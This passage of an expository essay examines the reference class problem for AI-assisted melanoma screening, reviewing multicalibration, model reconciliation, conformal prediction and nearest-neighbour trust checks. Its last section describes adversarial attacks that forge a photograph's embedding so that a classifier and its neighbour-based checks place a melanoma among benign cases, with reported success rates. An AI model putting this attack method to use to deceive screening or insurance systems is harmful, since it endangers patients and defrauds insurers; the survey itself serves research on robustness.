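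In this example it ignores a very important one. The photograph doesn't show that the lesion has changed, so most of the ten neighbours may be lesions that hadn't changed for years. The doctor knows about the change and has to correct for it herself. If she multiplies the odds in the same way as for Fred, using 5% malignant in the whole store, 10% among the neighbours and 26% among changed lesions, she gets about 43% malignant, and the benign share falls from 90% to 57%. This assumes that the change and the resemblance are independent evidence, which may be false, because changed lesions probably look different. But a doctor who simply accepted "nine out of ten" would be using a class that ignores the change, which is the most worrying thing her patient told her.

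### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Buchholz argues that some deep networks overcome the reference class problem when the aim is prediction. Philosophers have asked for a narrow class, reliable statistics and homogeneity, which he says seem impossible to have together. A narrow class takes account of many properties. But a conventional statistical model with many properties and relatively few cases overfits, so its predictions aren't reliable. A formula like Akaike's prevents this by keeping the model simple, but if thousands of properties are relevant, a simple model has to leave most of them out.

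Large networks often avoid this dilemma. As a network gets bigger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the usual theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaks at about the size where the network can just fit every training case, then falls again, typically to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. It may occur because the standard training method tends to find solutions with small weights, even when it isn't set up to favor them, which makes the trained network simpler than its size suggests.

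Buchholz matches these findings to the philosophers' requirements. A photograph contains a value for every pixel, which is like describing the lesion by thousands of properties, so the class is extremely narrow. A large training set makes the statistics reliable. Training continues until the error can't be reduced further, so the network must be using every relevant property. The tendency towards small weights reduces the influence of irrelevant ones. He concludes that the class is both narrow and homogeneous.

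The argument explains why a network can predict well from thousands of features where Cheng's method would struggle, but its last steps are less convincing. A property that reduces error on the training cases may be relevant only in those cases. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' bird classifier relied on compression marks that were relevant in its training data but useless on other photographs. Buchholz assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, but this presupposes that the case store is a suitable reference class for the next patient, which is part of what the hospital needs to find out.

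High accuracy also doesn't determine the probability for one person. Two networks could be right equally often across all patients, yet one could give this patient a 60% chance of having a benign lesion and the other 90%. Developers can narrow the range by requiring predictions to match the observed frequencies in many classes at once, a condition called multicalibration, but this condition applies to groups rather than to individual patients.

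Buchholz acknowledges that training may not find the best available solution. His argument covers only networks that work reliably, and slight changes to an input can fool many networks. "Narrow" means narrow given the recorded features, so a network given only photographs doesn't take account of recent change. He also leaves open whether the representations in a network's layers bear on the problem, and the lesion screen's distances come from those representations.

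His argument is only about prediction, and this is its most important limit when applied to past cases. He says that explanation requires classes defined by properties people can understand, and pixel values are not such properties. So even if he is right, his argument supports the network's own probability, not the count of neighbours displayed beside it. Suppose the network gives the lesion a 97% chance of being benign, and nine of the ten neighbours are benign. The 97% reflects whatever the network learned to use in the photograph. The 90% comes from ten cases chosen by a distance measure that also counts differences with no effect on the output. A doctor who sees both numbers has to choose between two reference classes without being shown how either was drawn.

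## Whether many predictions ease the reference class problem

Buchholz argues that large networks find the right class for each patient. If they did, equally accurate networks should give the same patient roughly the same probability. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert reply that such networks often disagree, and consider this disagreement, known as predictive multiplicity, strong evidence against him.

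The choice of risk tool can decide how doctors treat people. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated tools for scoring heart disease risk. Guidelines recommend aspirin for patients at high risk but not at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which tool the doctor used.

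Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is easier to handle when a hospital makes thousands of predictions. They accept that data can't settle which class to use for one person. But if two models disagree about many patients, there are enough of them to count outcomes and show that at least one of the models is wrong.

### Consistency with many classes at once

Let f(e) be the probability that a model gives to person e, and let F(e) be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Roth and Tolbert call the model ε-consistent with a reference class S if

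|E[f(e) | e in S] − E[F(e) | e in S]| ≤ ε

To pass the test, the model's average prediction for a class must be within ε of the observed frequency in that class. Of the hospital's 150 lesions that had changed in the past year, 74% were benign. If the network gives those lesions an average probability of 85% of being benign, it is off by 11 percentage points and fails the test for ε = 0.05. The test doesn't require anyone to know the true probability for any single patient.

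Multicalibration requires this consistency for every class in a chosen collection, including overlapping classes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in a stricter form, which also requires the consistency to hold among members of a class who received the same prediction. Otherwise a bank could give everybody in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a mortgage. Its predictions would be right on average, but it would turn away the people there who could easily repay. Even the stricter condition doesn't prevent this if the neighbourhood is the only class in the collection, so the collection has to include smaller groups within it.

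The collection can't include every group, because once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always pick out a set of people who did better than predicted. Nobody can tell whether the model overlooked something about them or they were just lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to classes that contain at least a certain share of the population and that a fairly simple computation can identify from the recorded data, such as combinations of four features. Within those limits, their algorithm can correct any existing model without increasing its squared error. The number of cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.

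The classical rules tell the doctor to pick one class, whereas a multicalibrated model has to respect the frequencies in all of them. But this still doesn't determine the probability for a patient who belongs to several. Here are two models for the hospital's lesions:

| Stored lesions | Number | Model A: chance benign | Model B: chance benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and changed | 20 | 60% | 90% |
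| Changed, but not over 60 | 130 | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| Over 60, but not changed | 3,980 | 88.1% | 88.0% |

Both models average 74% for changed lesions and 88% for patients over 60, exactly matching the observed rates. But Model A gives the 62-year-old whose lesion has changed 60%, while Model B gives her 90%. Adding the top row to the collection would count against Model B, because only 12 of those 20 lesions were benign. However, 20 cases are too few to choose between Model A and a third model that gives her 75%.

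### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement itself to find the class worth checking. Their procedure takes two models and repeats these steps:

1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Separate the cases where Model A's prediction is higher from those where Model B's is higher.
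3. In each of these groups, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency.
4. Choose the group and model for which a correction would reduce the overall squared error most. Add the difference between the observed frequency and the model's average to all its predictions in that group.

For example, suppose Model A gives a higher chance of "benign" than Model B for 2,000 of 20,000 patients. In that group, Model A's predictions average 0.70 and Model B's average 0.40, while 62% of the lesions are benign. Model A is on average 0.08 too high and Model B is 0.22 too low, so the procedure adds 0.22 to Model B's prediction for every patient in the group. A prediction of 0.35 becomes 0.57.

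This reduces Model B's squared error in the group by 0.22², or about 0.048. To see why, take a case with prediction f and outcome y. Adding Δ to the prediction reduces its squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The procedure sets Δ to the average of y − f across the group, so the average reduction in squared error within the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Since the group contains a tenth of all patients, Model B's squared error over the whole population falls by about 0.0048.

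The same calculation shows why the procedure has to end. As long as it continues, the disputed cases make up at least a share α of the population, so one of the two groups contains at least α/2. The models' averages in that group differ by more than ε, so the observed frequency must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Correcting that model reduces its squared error over the population by at least

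(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

Roth and colleagues also round each correction to a grid of values, which helps them prove that results from a sample carry over to the population. Rounding costs at most half of the reduction, leaving αε²/16 per round. If the models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, which can't fall below zero, the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

With starting errors of 0.1 each and α = ε = 0.1, the process takes at most 3,200 rounds, which a computer can do quickly. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features. Roth and colleagues point out that it would be the same if each record listed the position of every molecule in a person's body.

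The procedure also works in practice. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it on pairs of similarly accurate models for five data sets, including COMPAS, and the models soon gave almost identical predictions. They also showed that if a minority group is large enough, reconciling other models with one that is accurate for that group makes them more accurate for it too.

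The procedure's main drawback is that it needs many labelled cases that neither model was trained on, since a model can match its own training cases far better than new ones. If we ignore constant factors, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring the predictions of two models with squared errors of 0.1 within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. The hospital has only 20,000 photographs, and it has already used them for training.

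### Models that agree and are wrong

Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement but not truth. They imagine a place where the chance of rain is 50% every day, and another where God decided at random, before time began, which days would be wet and which dry, so that each day's chance of rain is either 0% or 100%. The weather records of the two places would look the same. If two forecasters both predict 50% every day in the place where God decided the weather, they agree with each other and match the records, but their probability is wrong every day.

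Models can also agree before anyone reconciles them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity about the average squared difference D between two models' predictions:

D = 2(MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 MSE_average)

MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the models' mean squared errors, and MSE_average is the error of a third model that averages their predictions. If averaging hardly reduces the error, the two models' predictions can't differ much. With errors of 0.100 for each model and 0.098 for the average, D is 0.008, so the predictions typically differ by about 0.09.

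They use this to derive a practical rule for a method that trains k models and combines them. The expected D between two such combinations is at most four times the drop in error from doubling k, so a developer can keep doubling k until the error stops falling. They prove similar results for neural networks, assuming that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training may not do.

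But the error can stop falling while the models are still bad. In an example based on theirs, one in a million of the available models predicts perfectly and the rest are useless. Two combinations of a thousand models each will then almost certainly agree with each other and predict badly.

All of a hospital's models could miss the same rare melanoma. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, note that reconciliation doesn't address such a shared bias, because the models don't disagree about it. They add a remedy that finds each new input's nearest neighbours among labelled cases held back from training and checks whether a model's errors on them mostly go in one direction. If so, it shifts the model's prediction for the new input by the average of those errors.

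However, neighbours can be a poor guide to the correction. Suppose the network gave each of the ten lesions nearest to the patient's a 97% chance of being benign, and nine of them were. Its predictions were 0.03 too low for those nine and 0.97 too high for the malignant one. Since nine of the ten predictions were too low, the rule would propose raising the patient's chance of a benign lesion to 100%. Haghighat and colleagues include a safeguard that would reject this change because it would increase the average squared error on the neighbours from 0.095 to 0.1.

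They also reverse training labels that strongly contradict the average prediction of all the good models, which is riskier for a case store. This makes sense if the labels are recording errors, but a real melanoma that every model misses would also be relabeled "benign". If the lesion screen used the reversed labels, it would show doctors that melanoma as a reassuring precedent.

### Small groups and single patients

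Even when reconciliation succeeds, its guarantee is weak for small groups. Roth and colleagues prove that for any class containing a share μ of the population, the average predictions of two reconciled models differ by at most

α/μ + ε

If α and ε are both 0.05, the two averages for patients over 60, who make up a fifth of the hospital's store, could still differ by 0.30. Changed lesions make up 0.75% of the store, and for them the formula gives 6.7, which sets no limit because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. All 150 changed lesions could be among the 5% of cases on which the models still disagree.

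Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey who is in that position. Two models agree about 99% of people, but not about him, and he has little reason to care about the other 99%. Roth and colleagues reply that because few people are in his situation, an organisation can treat them differently. It could refer them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them. The hospital could offer a biopsy to everyone its models still disagree about. That seems a good policy, but it doesn't help a patient if the models agree and are both wrong about her.

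The share of benign lesions among the ten nearest cases is also a prediction, so the hospital could reconcile it with the network's. This would help a doctor who sees 97% from the network and nine out of ten from the neighbours. Suppose we take all patients for whom the network's figure is clearly higher than the neighbours'. Among them, the network's figure averages 96%, the neighbours' averages 85%, and 94% of the lesions are benign. The procedure would raise the neighbours' figure by 9 percentage points, and the doctor would learn that the network's figure is closer to the truth on average when it is clearly the higher of the two.

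However, her patient's ten photographs would then appear next to a corrected figure of 99%, which no one could get by counting the photographs. Neither prediction takes account of the recent change in the lesion, so reconciling them can't show her how much the change matters, and she still has to choose a class for this patient.

### What one person's score means

People often defend calibration by saying that it gives a score the same meaning for everyone. If a risk score is calibrated for both Black and white people, for instance, a judge can supposedly read it in the same way for any defendant. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this doesn't follow, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone in eight groups of equal size has a risk score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of some outcome. The actual frequencies are:

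| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated for both races, both ages and every combination of the two. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 indicates a probability of 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three.

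Adding sex to the list of groups would fix this example, but the next person may have a disability or some other relevant feature that isn't on the list. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because otherwise someone can define a group of the people it gets wrong. Hu therefore thinks that multicalibration makes scores more accurate without giving them a single meaning for each person. She adds that if we knew the right class for everybody, we could look up its frequency and wouldn't need calibration to interpret a score.

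Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, draws a very different conclusion from similar facts. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. In one of his examples, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on figures for women with a particular genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to call this her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method. Another method could give a different number, and neither would be her "true" risk.

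What makes such numbers useful, on his account, is that they add up correctly. Predictions p₁, …, p_d are calibrated on a set of events if

p₁ + … + p_d = the number of those events that happen

Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, your average annoyance is 1 − p if you carry it and 3p if you leave it at home, so carrying it is better when p is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days when you carry it and on the days when you don't, you can predict your total annoyance exactly without knowing which days will be wet. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because we can choose a method we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

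Having many predictions helps a hospital plan its services. If it sends home 10,000 patients whose predicted chance of melanoma averages 0.5%, and the predictions are calibrated on that group, it will miss about 50 melanomas. It can decide whether that is acceptable without settling what any one patient's probability is.

But choosing "the sets we care about" means choosing reference classes. A court that uses Emily's score has to decide whether the totals need to be right for women as well as for each race. That choice also may not settle the prediction for one person, since Models A and B were both calibrated on changed lesions and on patients over 60 but gave the same patient 60% and 90%. Höltgen has moved the problem from the individual to the method, where data can help more. He also concedes that when someone makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for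 breast cancer, we can't expect the predictions to be calibrated on such a small set, and he suggests more caution in those cases.

Hu's objection is therefore stronger for a doctor with a single patient. But no statistical evidence can meet its standard, so it is a better argument against what people claim for calibrated scores than against using them. If the network is calibrated, the doctor can truthfully say that about 97% of patients with a score of 97% had benign lesions, but not that her patient's chance of a benign lesion is 97% whichever group we put the patient in.

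Sometimes she can decide without knowing which class is right. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning as for the umbrella, she should order a biopsy if the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. For this patient, the chance is 3% according to the network, 10% according to the ten neighbours, and between 5% and 40% according to the other classes in the hospital's records. All of these are above 2%, so she should order the biopsy whichever she uses. If they ranged from 0.5% to 5% instead, the decision would depend on which class she chose.

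## Testing whether the stored cases support an output

The ten neighbours are a useful reference class only if they resemble the patient's lesion. The method would find ten neighbours even for a photograph of a car, and nine of them might be labelled "benign". To test the resemblance, a hospital can hold some labelled lesions back from training and measure how well the stored cases support their known diagnoses. It can then check whether a new patient's output has as much support as those diagnoses did.

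### Counting disagreement at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) turned this comparison into a score. They looked for neighbours at every layer of the network, not just the last. They reasoned that if a network gets an input wrong, some layer must have moved the input away from cases of its own class and towards cases of another, so the neighbours' labels should differ from layer to layer.

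At each layer, the method finds the k stored cases with the highest cosine similarity to the input. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours that disagree:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

It also computes this count for every held-out case, using the case's true label. The support for label j is then

p_j(x) = (number of held-out cases with a count of at least α(x, j)) / (number of held-out cases)

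The method outputs the label with the highest p_j, along with two scores:

credibility = the highest p_j

confidence = 1 − the second-highest p_j

Suppose the lesion network has three layers and the method finds five neighbours at each. Of these 15 neighbours, 12 are benign and the 3 malignant ones disagree with "benign". If 40 of 100 held-out lesions have 3 or more disagreeing neighbours, the support for "benign" is 0.40. Twelve neighbours disagree with "malignant". If only 2 of the held-out lesions have 12 or more disagreeing neighbours, the support for "malignant" is 0.02. The output is "benign", with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.98.

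This means that 40% of the held-out lesions had at least as much disagreement about their true diagnosis, so 3 out of 15 is not unusual. It doesn't mean that the lesion has a 40% chance of being benign. A credibility near zero would be a warning that the stored cases don't support the output. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) found an average credibility of 0.66 for ordinary handwritten digits, but also showed that attackers can forge high credibility.

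### Early results

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer. Letting the neighbours choose the output changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on three image tasks. They then gave two of the networks, each with 750 held-out cases, images unlike their training data:

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Network's own average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
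| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The paper's summary gives credibility as below 10% and the network's probability as 20% to 50%, but only the handwritten-digit network had credibility that low. The comparison is also a little unfair to the network, because the highest of ten probabilities can't be below 10%, whereas credibility can fall to zero. A better test is to compare how many unfamiliar inputs each score catches for the same number of false alarms.

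Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to find errors in the data. They looked for test images where the method strongly supported a different label from the recorded one. Several were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9. A hospital could look for doubtful diagnoses in the same way.

However, the count depends only on the neighbours' labels, not on how far away they are. That matters less with ten equally common digits, because about nine in ten randomly chosen neighbours would disagree with any given label. But 95% of the stored lesions are benign, so the output "benign" could still get high credibility for a photograph of a car if its neighbours were more or less random.

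### Measuring distance

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun, Ming and colleagues use only distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. They scale every embedding to length 1 and measure the straight-line distance from the input to its k-th nearest stored case. If the distance is above a threshold, they treat the input as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs fall below it, which requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

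For a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, 29% of unfamiliar images passed this check, compared with 58% for a check based on the network's own highest probability. The advantage was smaller for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the figures were 55% and 67%. With the ImageNet network, 11% of close-ups of textures passed the first check, but 78% of pictures of places did.

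Training the model to give images of the same class similar embeddings reduced the 29% to 11% and the 55% to 38%. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 lowered the share that passed by 61 percentage points in one ImageNet test. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, which can be far apart without scaling even when they point in similar directions.

The check worked about as well with a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and a proportionally smaller k. It therefore measures how crowded a region of the embedding space is, so a good result doesn't show that any particular stored case is a good precedent.

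The trust score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, does take account of labels:

trust score = distance to the nearest case with another label / distance to the nearest case with the predicted label

The trust score of an output is the distance from the input to the nearest stored case with a different label, divided by the distance to the nearest case with the same label as the output. If the nearest benign lesion is at distance 2 and the nearest malignant one is at distance 5, the output "benign" has a trust score of 2.5. A score below 1 means that a case with another label is closer. Before computing the score, developers can remove a fraction of each class's cases that lie in sparse regions, since these may be outliers.

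But the score is also 2.5 if the distances are 20 and 50, so it doesn't show the doctor that both lesions are too far away to be relevant. Sun and colleagues' check would catch this, though it would pass a lesion halfway between a cluster of moles and a cluster of melanomas, as long as the lesion was close enough to both. A hospital would do well to use both checks.

On five small data sets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect outputs better than the models' own confidence did. It gave little or no improvement for image networks, and the result for photographs in 100 classes was essentially negative. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high enough score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. If 40% of lesions that look like the patient's are malignant, it will label all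 of them benign and be wrong about that 40%.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar embeddings

All these checks rely on embeddings that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training an ordinary classifier does not encourage such embeddings. In one test, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped heavily. Given one dog and one familiar image, a standard distance measure rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

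Even when the embeddings contain the right information, the distance may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in the embedding that best separated them from familiar ones. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for other kinds.

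*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise reports that distance checks easily catch inputs from a very different source but often miss those close to the training data. This is a serious weakness for the lesion screen, because a doctor can recognise a photograph of a car without help but needs a warning about a rare melanoma that the network places among ordinary moles. The melanoma's neighbours would be close and nearly all benign.

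### From a score to a guarantee

Papernot and McDaniel's scores come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that lists all the labels that the held-out cases don't rule out. The hospital chooses an error rate ε, and the list includes every label whose p_j is above ε. The usual formula counts the new case along with the n held-out ones:

p_j(x) = (number of held-out cases with a count of at least α(x, j) + 1) / (n + 1)

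In the example, this gives 41/101 = 0.41 for "benign" and 3/101 = 0.03 for "malignant". With an error rate of 5%, the list contains only "benign", but with 1% it contains both.

If ε is 5%, the method guarantees that the list will include the true label for at least 95% of cases on average, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. The patient's count for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 101 counts, hers and those of the 100 held-out lesions. The list omits the true diagnosis only if her count is one of the five highest, and the chance of that is at most 5/101, or just under 5%. The guarantee holds for any network and any measure of disagreement, though a poor measure makes the lists longer.

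However, a method can average 95% and still fail for every patient in one group. If every patient in this hospital were given a list containing only "benign", the list would be right for 95% of them and wrong for everyone with a melanoma. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that a method can reach 90% by covering every familiar input and failing on the unfamiliar ones.

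One remedy is to calculate each label's support only from held-out cases with that label. The guarantee then applies to melanomas as a group. But 100 held-out lesions would include only about five melanomas, so the support for "malignant" could never be below 1/6 (about 0.17), and every patient's list would include it. To rule out "malignant" for anyone at an error rate of 5%, the hospital needs at least 19 held-out melanomas, so it would have to hold back about 380 lesions.

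### Language models

Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, applied these ideas to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that classify text. Their method, CONFIDE, uses the embeddings from one well-chosen layer and replaces the count of disagreeing neighbours with a ratio:

(average distance to the k nearest cases with label j) / (average distance to the k nearest cases with other labels)

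This ratio is essentially the reciprocal of the trust score, and CONFIDE compares it with the ratios for held-out cases. For each possible label, the user sees the nearest cases for and against it, with their distances. Vellore and Jha describe this as a consistency check, not a causal explanation.

In one example, a small BERT model had to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage. The nearest cases with each answer were almost equally far away, at 0.16 to 0.17, and the list included both answers. These are much clearer signs of doubt than the credibility of 0.379, which Vellore and Jha also treat as a warning. The lesion in the earlier example had a similar credibility, 0.40, even though one label was far ahead of the other.

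The averages for this task looked acceptable, but the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". Credibility averaged 0.58 for these 1,237 questions and 0.65 for those whose answer was "true", so users got hardly any warning from it. Calculating the support separately for each answer helped, but the lists still left out "false" too often. Vellore and Jha think the embeddings of the two kinds of question were too similar.

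CONFIDE also outputs its own best-supported label. Using that label raised the smallest BERT model's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 81.2% to 85.7%. For a medium-sized RoBERTa model, accuracy hardly changed on that task and fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on a reading-comprehension task.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses a separate encoder, rather than the language model's own embeddings, to measure how far a piece of code is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. It uses this distance to predict where a language model will make mistakes in finding security flaws. Developers could use this check with a model whose internals are secret. But the distance depends on how the encoder represents the code, and the language model may represent it quite differently.

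### When new cases come from a different source

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested several prediction tasks in which COVID-19 changed the data. On validation data, the lists included the true label for 84% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the task, with a target of 90%. On later data, they included it for 12% to 100%. Standard tests for a change in the data flagged every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where the guarantee failed from those where it held.

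A hospital could face the same problem after buying a new camera or starting to treat a different population. Statisticians can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. This works if only the mix of inputs has changed, but not if the same input now tends to have a different outcome.

The guarantee can also fail for language models because their answers can change even when the question doesn't. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that this can happen when a model is under social pressure to conform and the held-out answers came from a setting without that pressure. Reweighting the questions can't correct the failure, because the questions are the same in both settings.

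### One doctor with one patient

Even if nothing has changed, a guarantee for the average patient doesn't cover each individual. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

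A 95% guarantee for every possible combination of patient features would be better. Vovk, as well as Lei and Wasserman, had already proved that no method can provide this without further assumptions, unless its predictions are too vague to be useful. When features vary continuously, the store almost never contains anyone exactly like the new patient, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like her have very different outcomes from people who are nearly like her. For blood pressure, a method with this guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

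Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to achieve it is to make the lists omit the true label for at most a share αδ of all patients, because then they can't omit it for more than a share α of any such group. To guarantee 95% for every group as small as the changed lesions, which are 0.75% of the store, the overall error rate would have to be 0.05 × 0.0075, or about 4 in 10,000. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this, so the lists would nearly always have to include both diagnoses.

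Progress is possible if the guarantee has to cover only certain groups, such as patients within some distance of each other, or if we assume that similar patients have similar risks because risk changes smoothly. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) takes a more practical approach, using the trust score to make the lists more reliable for individual inputs. All three approaches require a measure of similarity that reflects melanoma risk, and distances between the network's embeddings may not reflect it.

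These checks are therefore most useful to a doctor with one patient when the patient fails them. At most 5% of familiar patients should have a credibility of 0.05 or less, using the formula that counts the new case. If this patient's credibility is 0.01, or the neighbours are unusually far away, the doctor has good reason to disregard the ten lesions. If the patient passes both checks, the doctor still can't say that the output has a 95% chance of being right for this patient. The checks, the network and the neighbours also don't take into account the recent change in the patient's lesion.

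The hospital could take the change into account by comparing her patient's lesion only with held-out lesions that had also changed. If it had held back 2,000 of its 20,000 lesions, about 15 of those would have changed. With 15 lesions, the support for either label could never be below 1/16, or about 6%. At an error rate of 5%, every patient whose lesion had changed would therefore get the same list, "benign or malignant".

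## Inputs and data crafted to sit among benign cases

The checks on the ten neighbours assume that nobody designed the photograph to pass them. That assumption is usually safe in a hospital, because a patient has no reason to disguise her melanoma. But suppose a life insurer uses the same network and asks applicants for photographs of their moles. A nurse compares each photograph with the applicant's skin, so an applicant can't send a picture of someone else's mole. An applicant with a melanoma would gain from a photograph that still looks like his lesion to the nurse but the network places among ordinary moles.

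### Forging a neighbourhood

Such photographs can exist because an embedding is much smaller than the image it represents. In one network that Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, studied, the input has 154,587 numbers and the embedding near the output has 4,096. Many different photographs must therefore share nearly the same embedding. Sabour and colleagues found that one of these usually lies very close to whatever photograph you start from. Given a source image I_s and a "guide" image I_g of something else, they looked for the image I that solves

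minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖², with every colour value of I within δ of its value in I_s

where φ(I) is the embedding of I. They mostly set δ to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

They tried this on 100 random pairs of images for each of six networks. In 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours. In one example, a photograph of a car had almost the same embedding as a photograph of a dog. The altered images' embeddings were also typical of those around them, so a check for unusually distant neighbours would probably pass them.

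Faint changes can have a large effect partly because a network adds up a great many values. If an entry of the embedding simply added or subtracted 154,587 values, changing each by 10 in the right direction would move it as far as switching about 6,000 of them from black to white. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sabour and colleagues got much weaker results when they replaced the network with a straight-line approximation of it. The distance between the altered image's embedding and the guide's was then still at least 80% of the original distance between the source's and the guide's. With the real network, they reduced it to 50% or less at most layers.

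The method needs access to the network's weights. It often failed on handwritten digits and on a network that had received extra training on a narrow set of images. Many medical classifiers are trained that way, so they may be harder to attack with this method.

### The attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

An attacker doesn't have to imitate one particular image. It is enough if most of the neighbours have the label he wants. Sitawarin and Wagner used this easier goal in 2019 to attack Papernot and McDaniel's method, which looks for neighbours at every layer and had seemed to resist attack. The images were handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

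| Test images | Accuracy | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Each pixel changed by at most 0.2 | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| About the same total change, but with no limit per pixel | 0.6% | 0.38 |

Credibility for the altered images is averaged over those that fooled the method. A hospital could refuse to rely on any output with credibility below 0.1. In this experiment, that rule would have missed 28% of the successful forgeries with the limit of 0.2 per pixel, even though the attack wasn't designed to produce high credibility. It would also have cut accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%.

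In one example, the 20 neighbours shown for an unaltered 6 (five at each of four layers) were all 6s. After the successful attacks, most of the neighbours were 5s, including almost all at the last layer. The neighbours at the first layer were still mostly 6s, a clue to the attack that a reader would have missed if shown only the last layer.

These results are old, and they come from a simple task and an attacker who knew the network, the case store and k. But they fit a pattern in which defences look strong until someone designs an attack specifically for them. Papernot and McDaniel had tested their method against a weaker attack, which in Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments reduced accuracy only to 88.9% with the same limit on the change to each pixel. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes other examples, including a leading defence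 that lasted less than a year.

Sitawarin and Wagner then improved their own attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020). They applied it to three defences that search for neighbours among a network's embeddings, including Papernot and McDaniel's. None was more robust than a network simply trained on altered images.

### Why forged cases are worse than no cases

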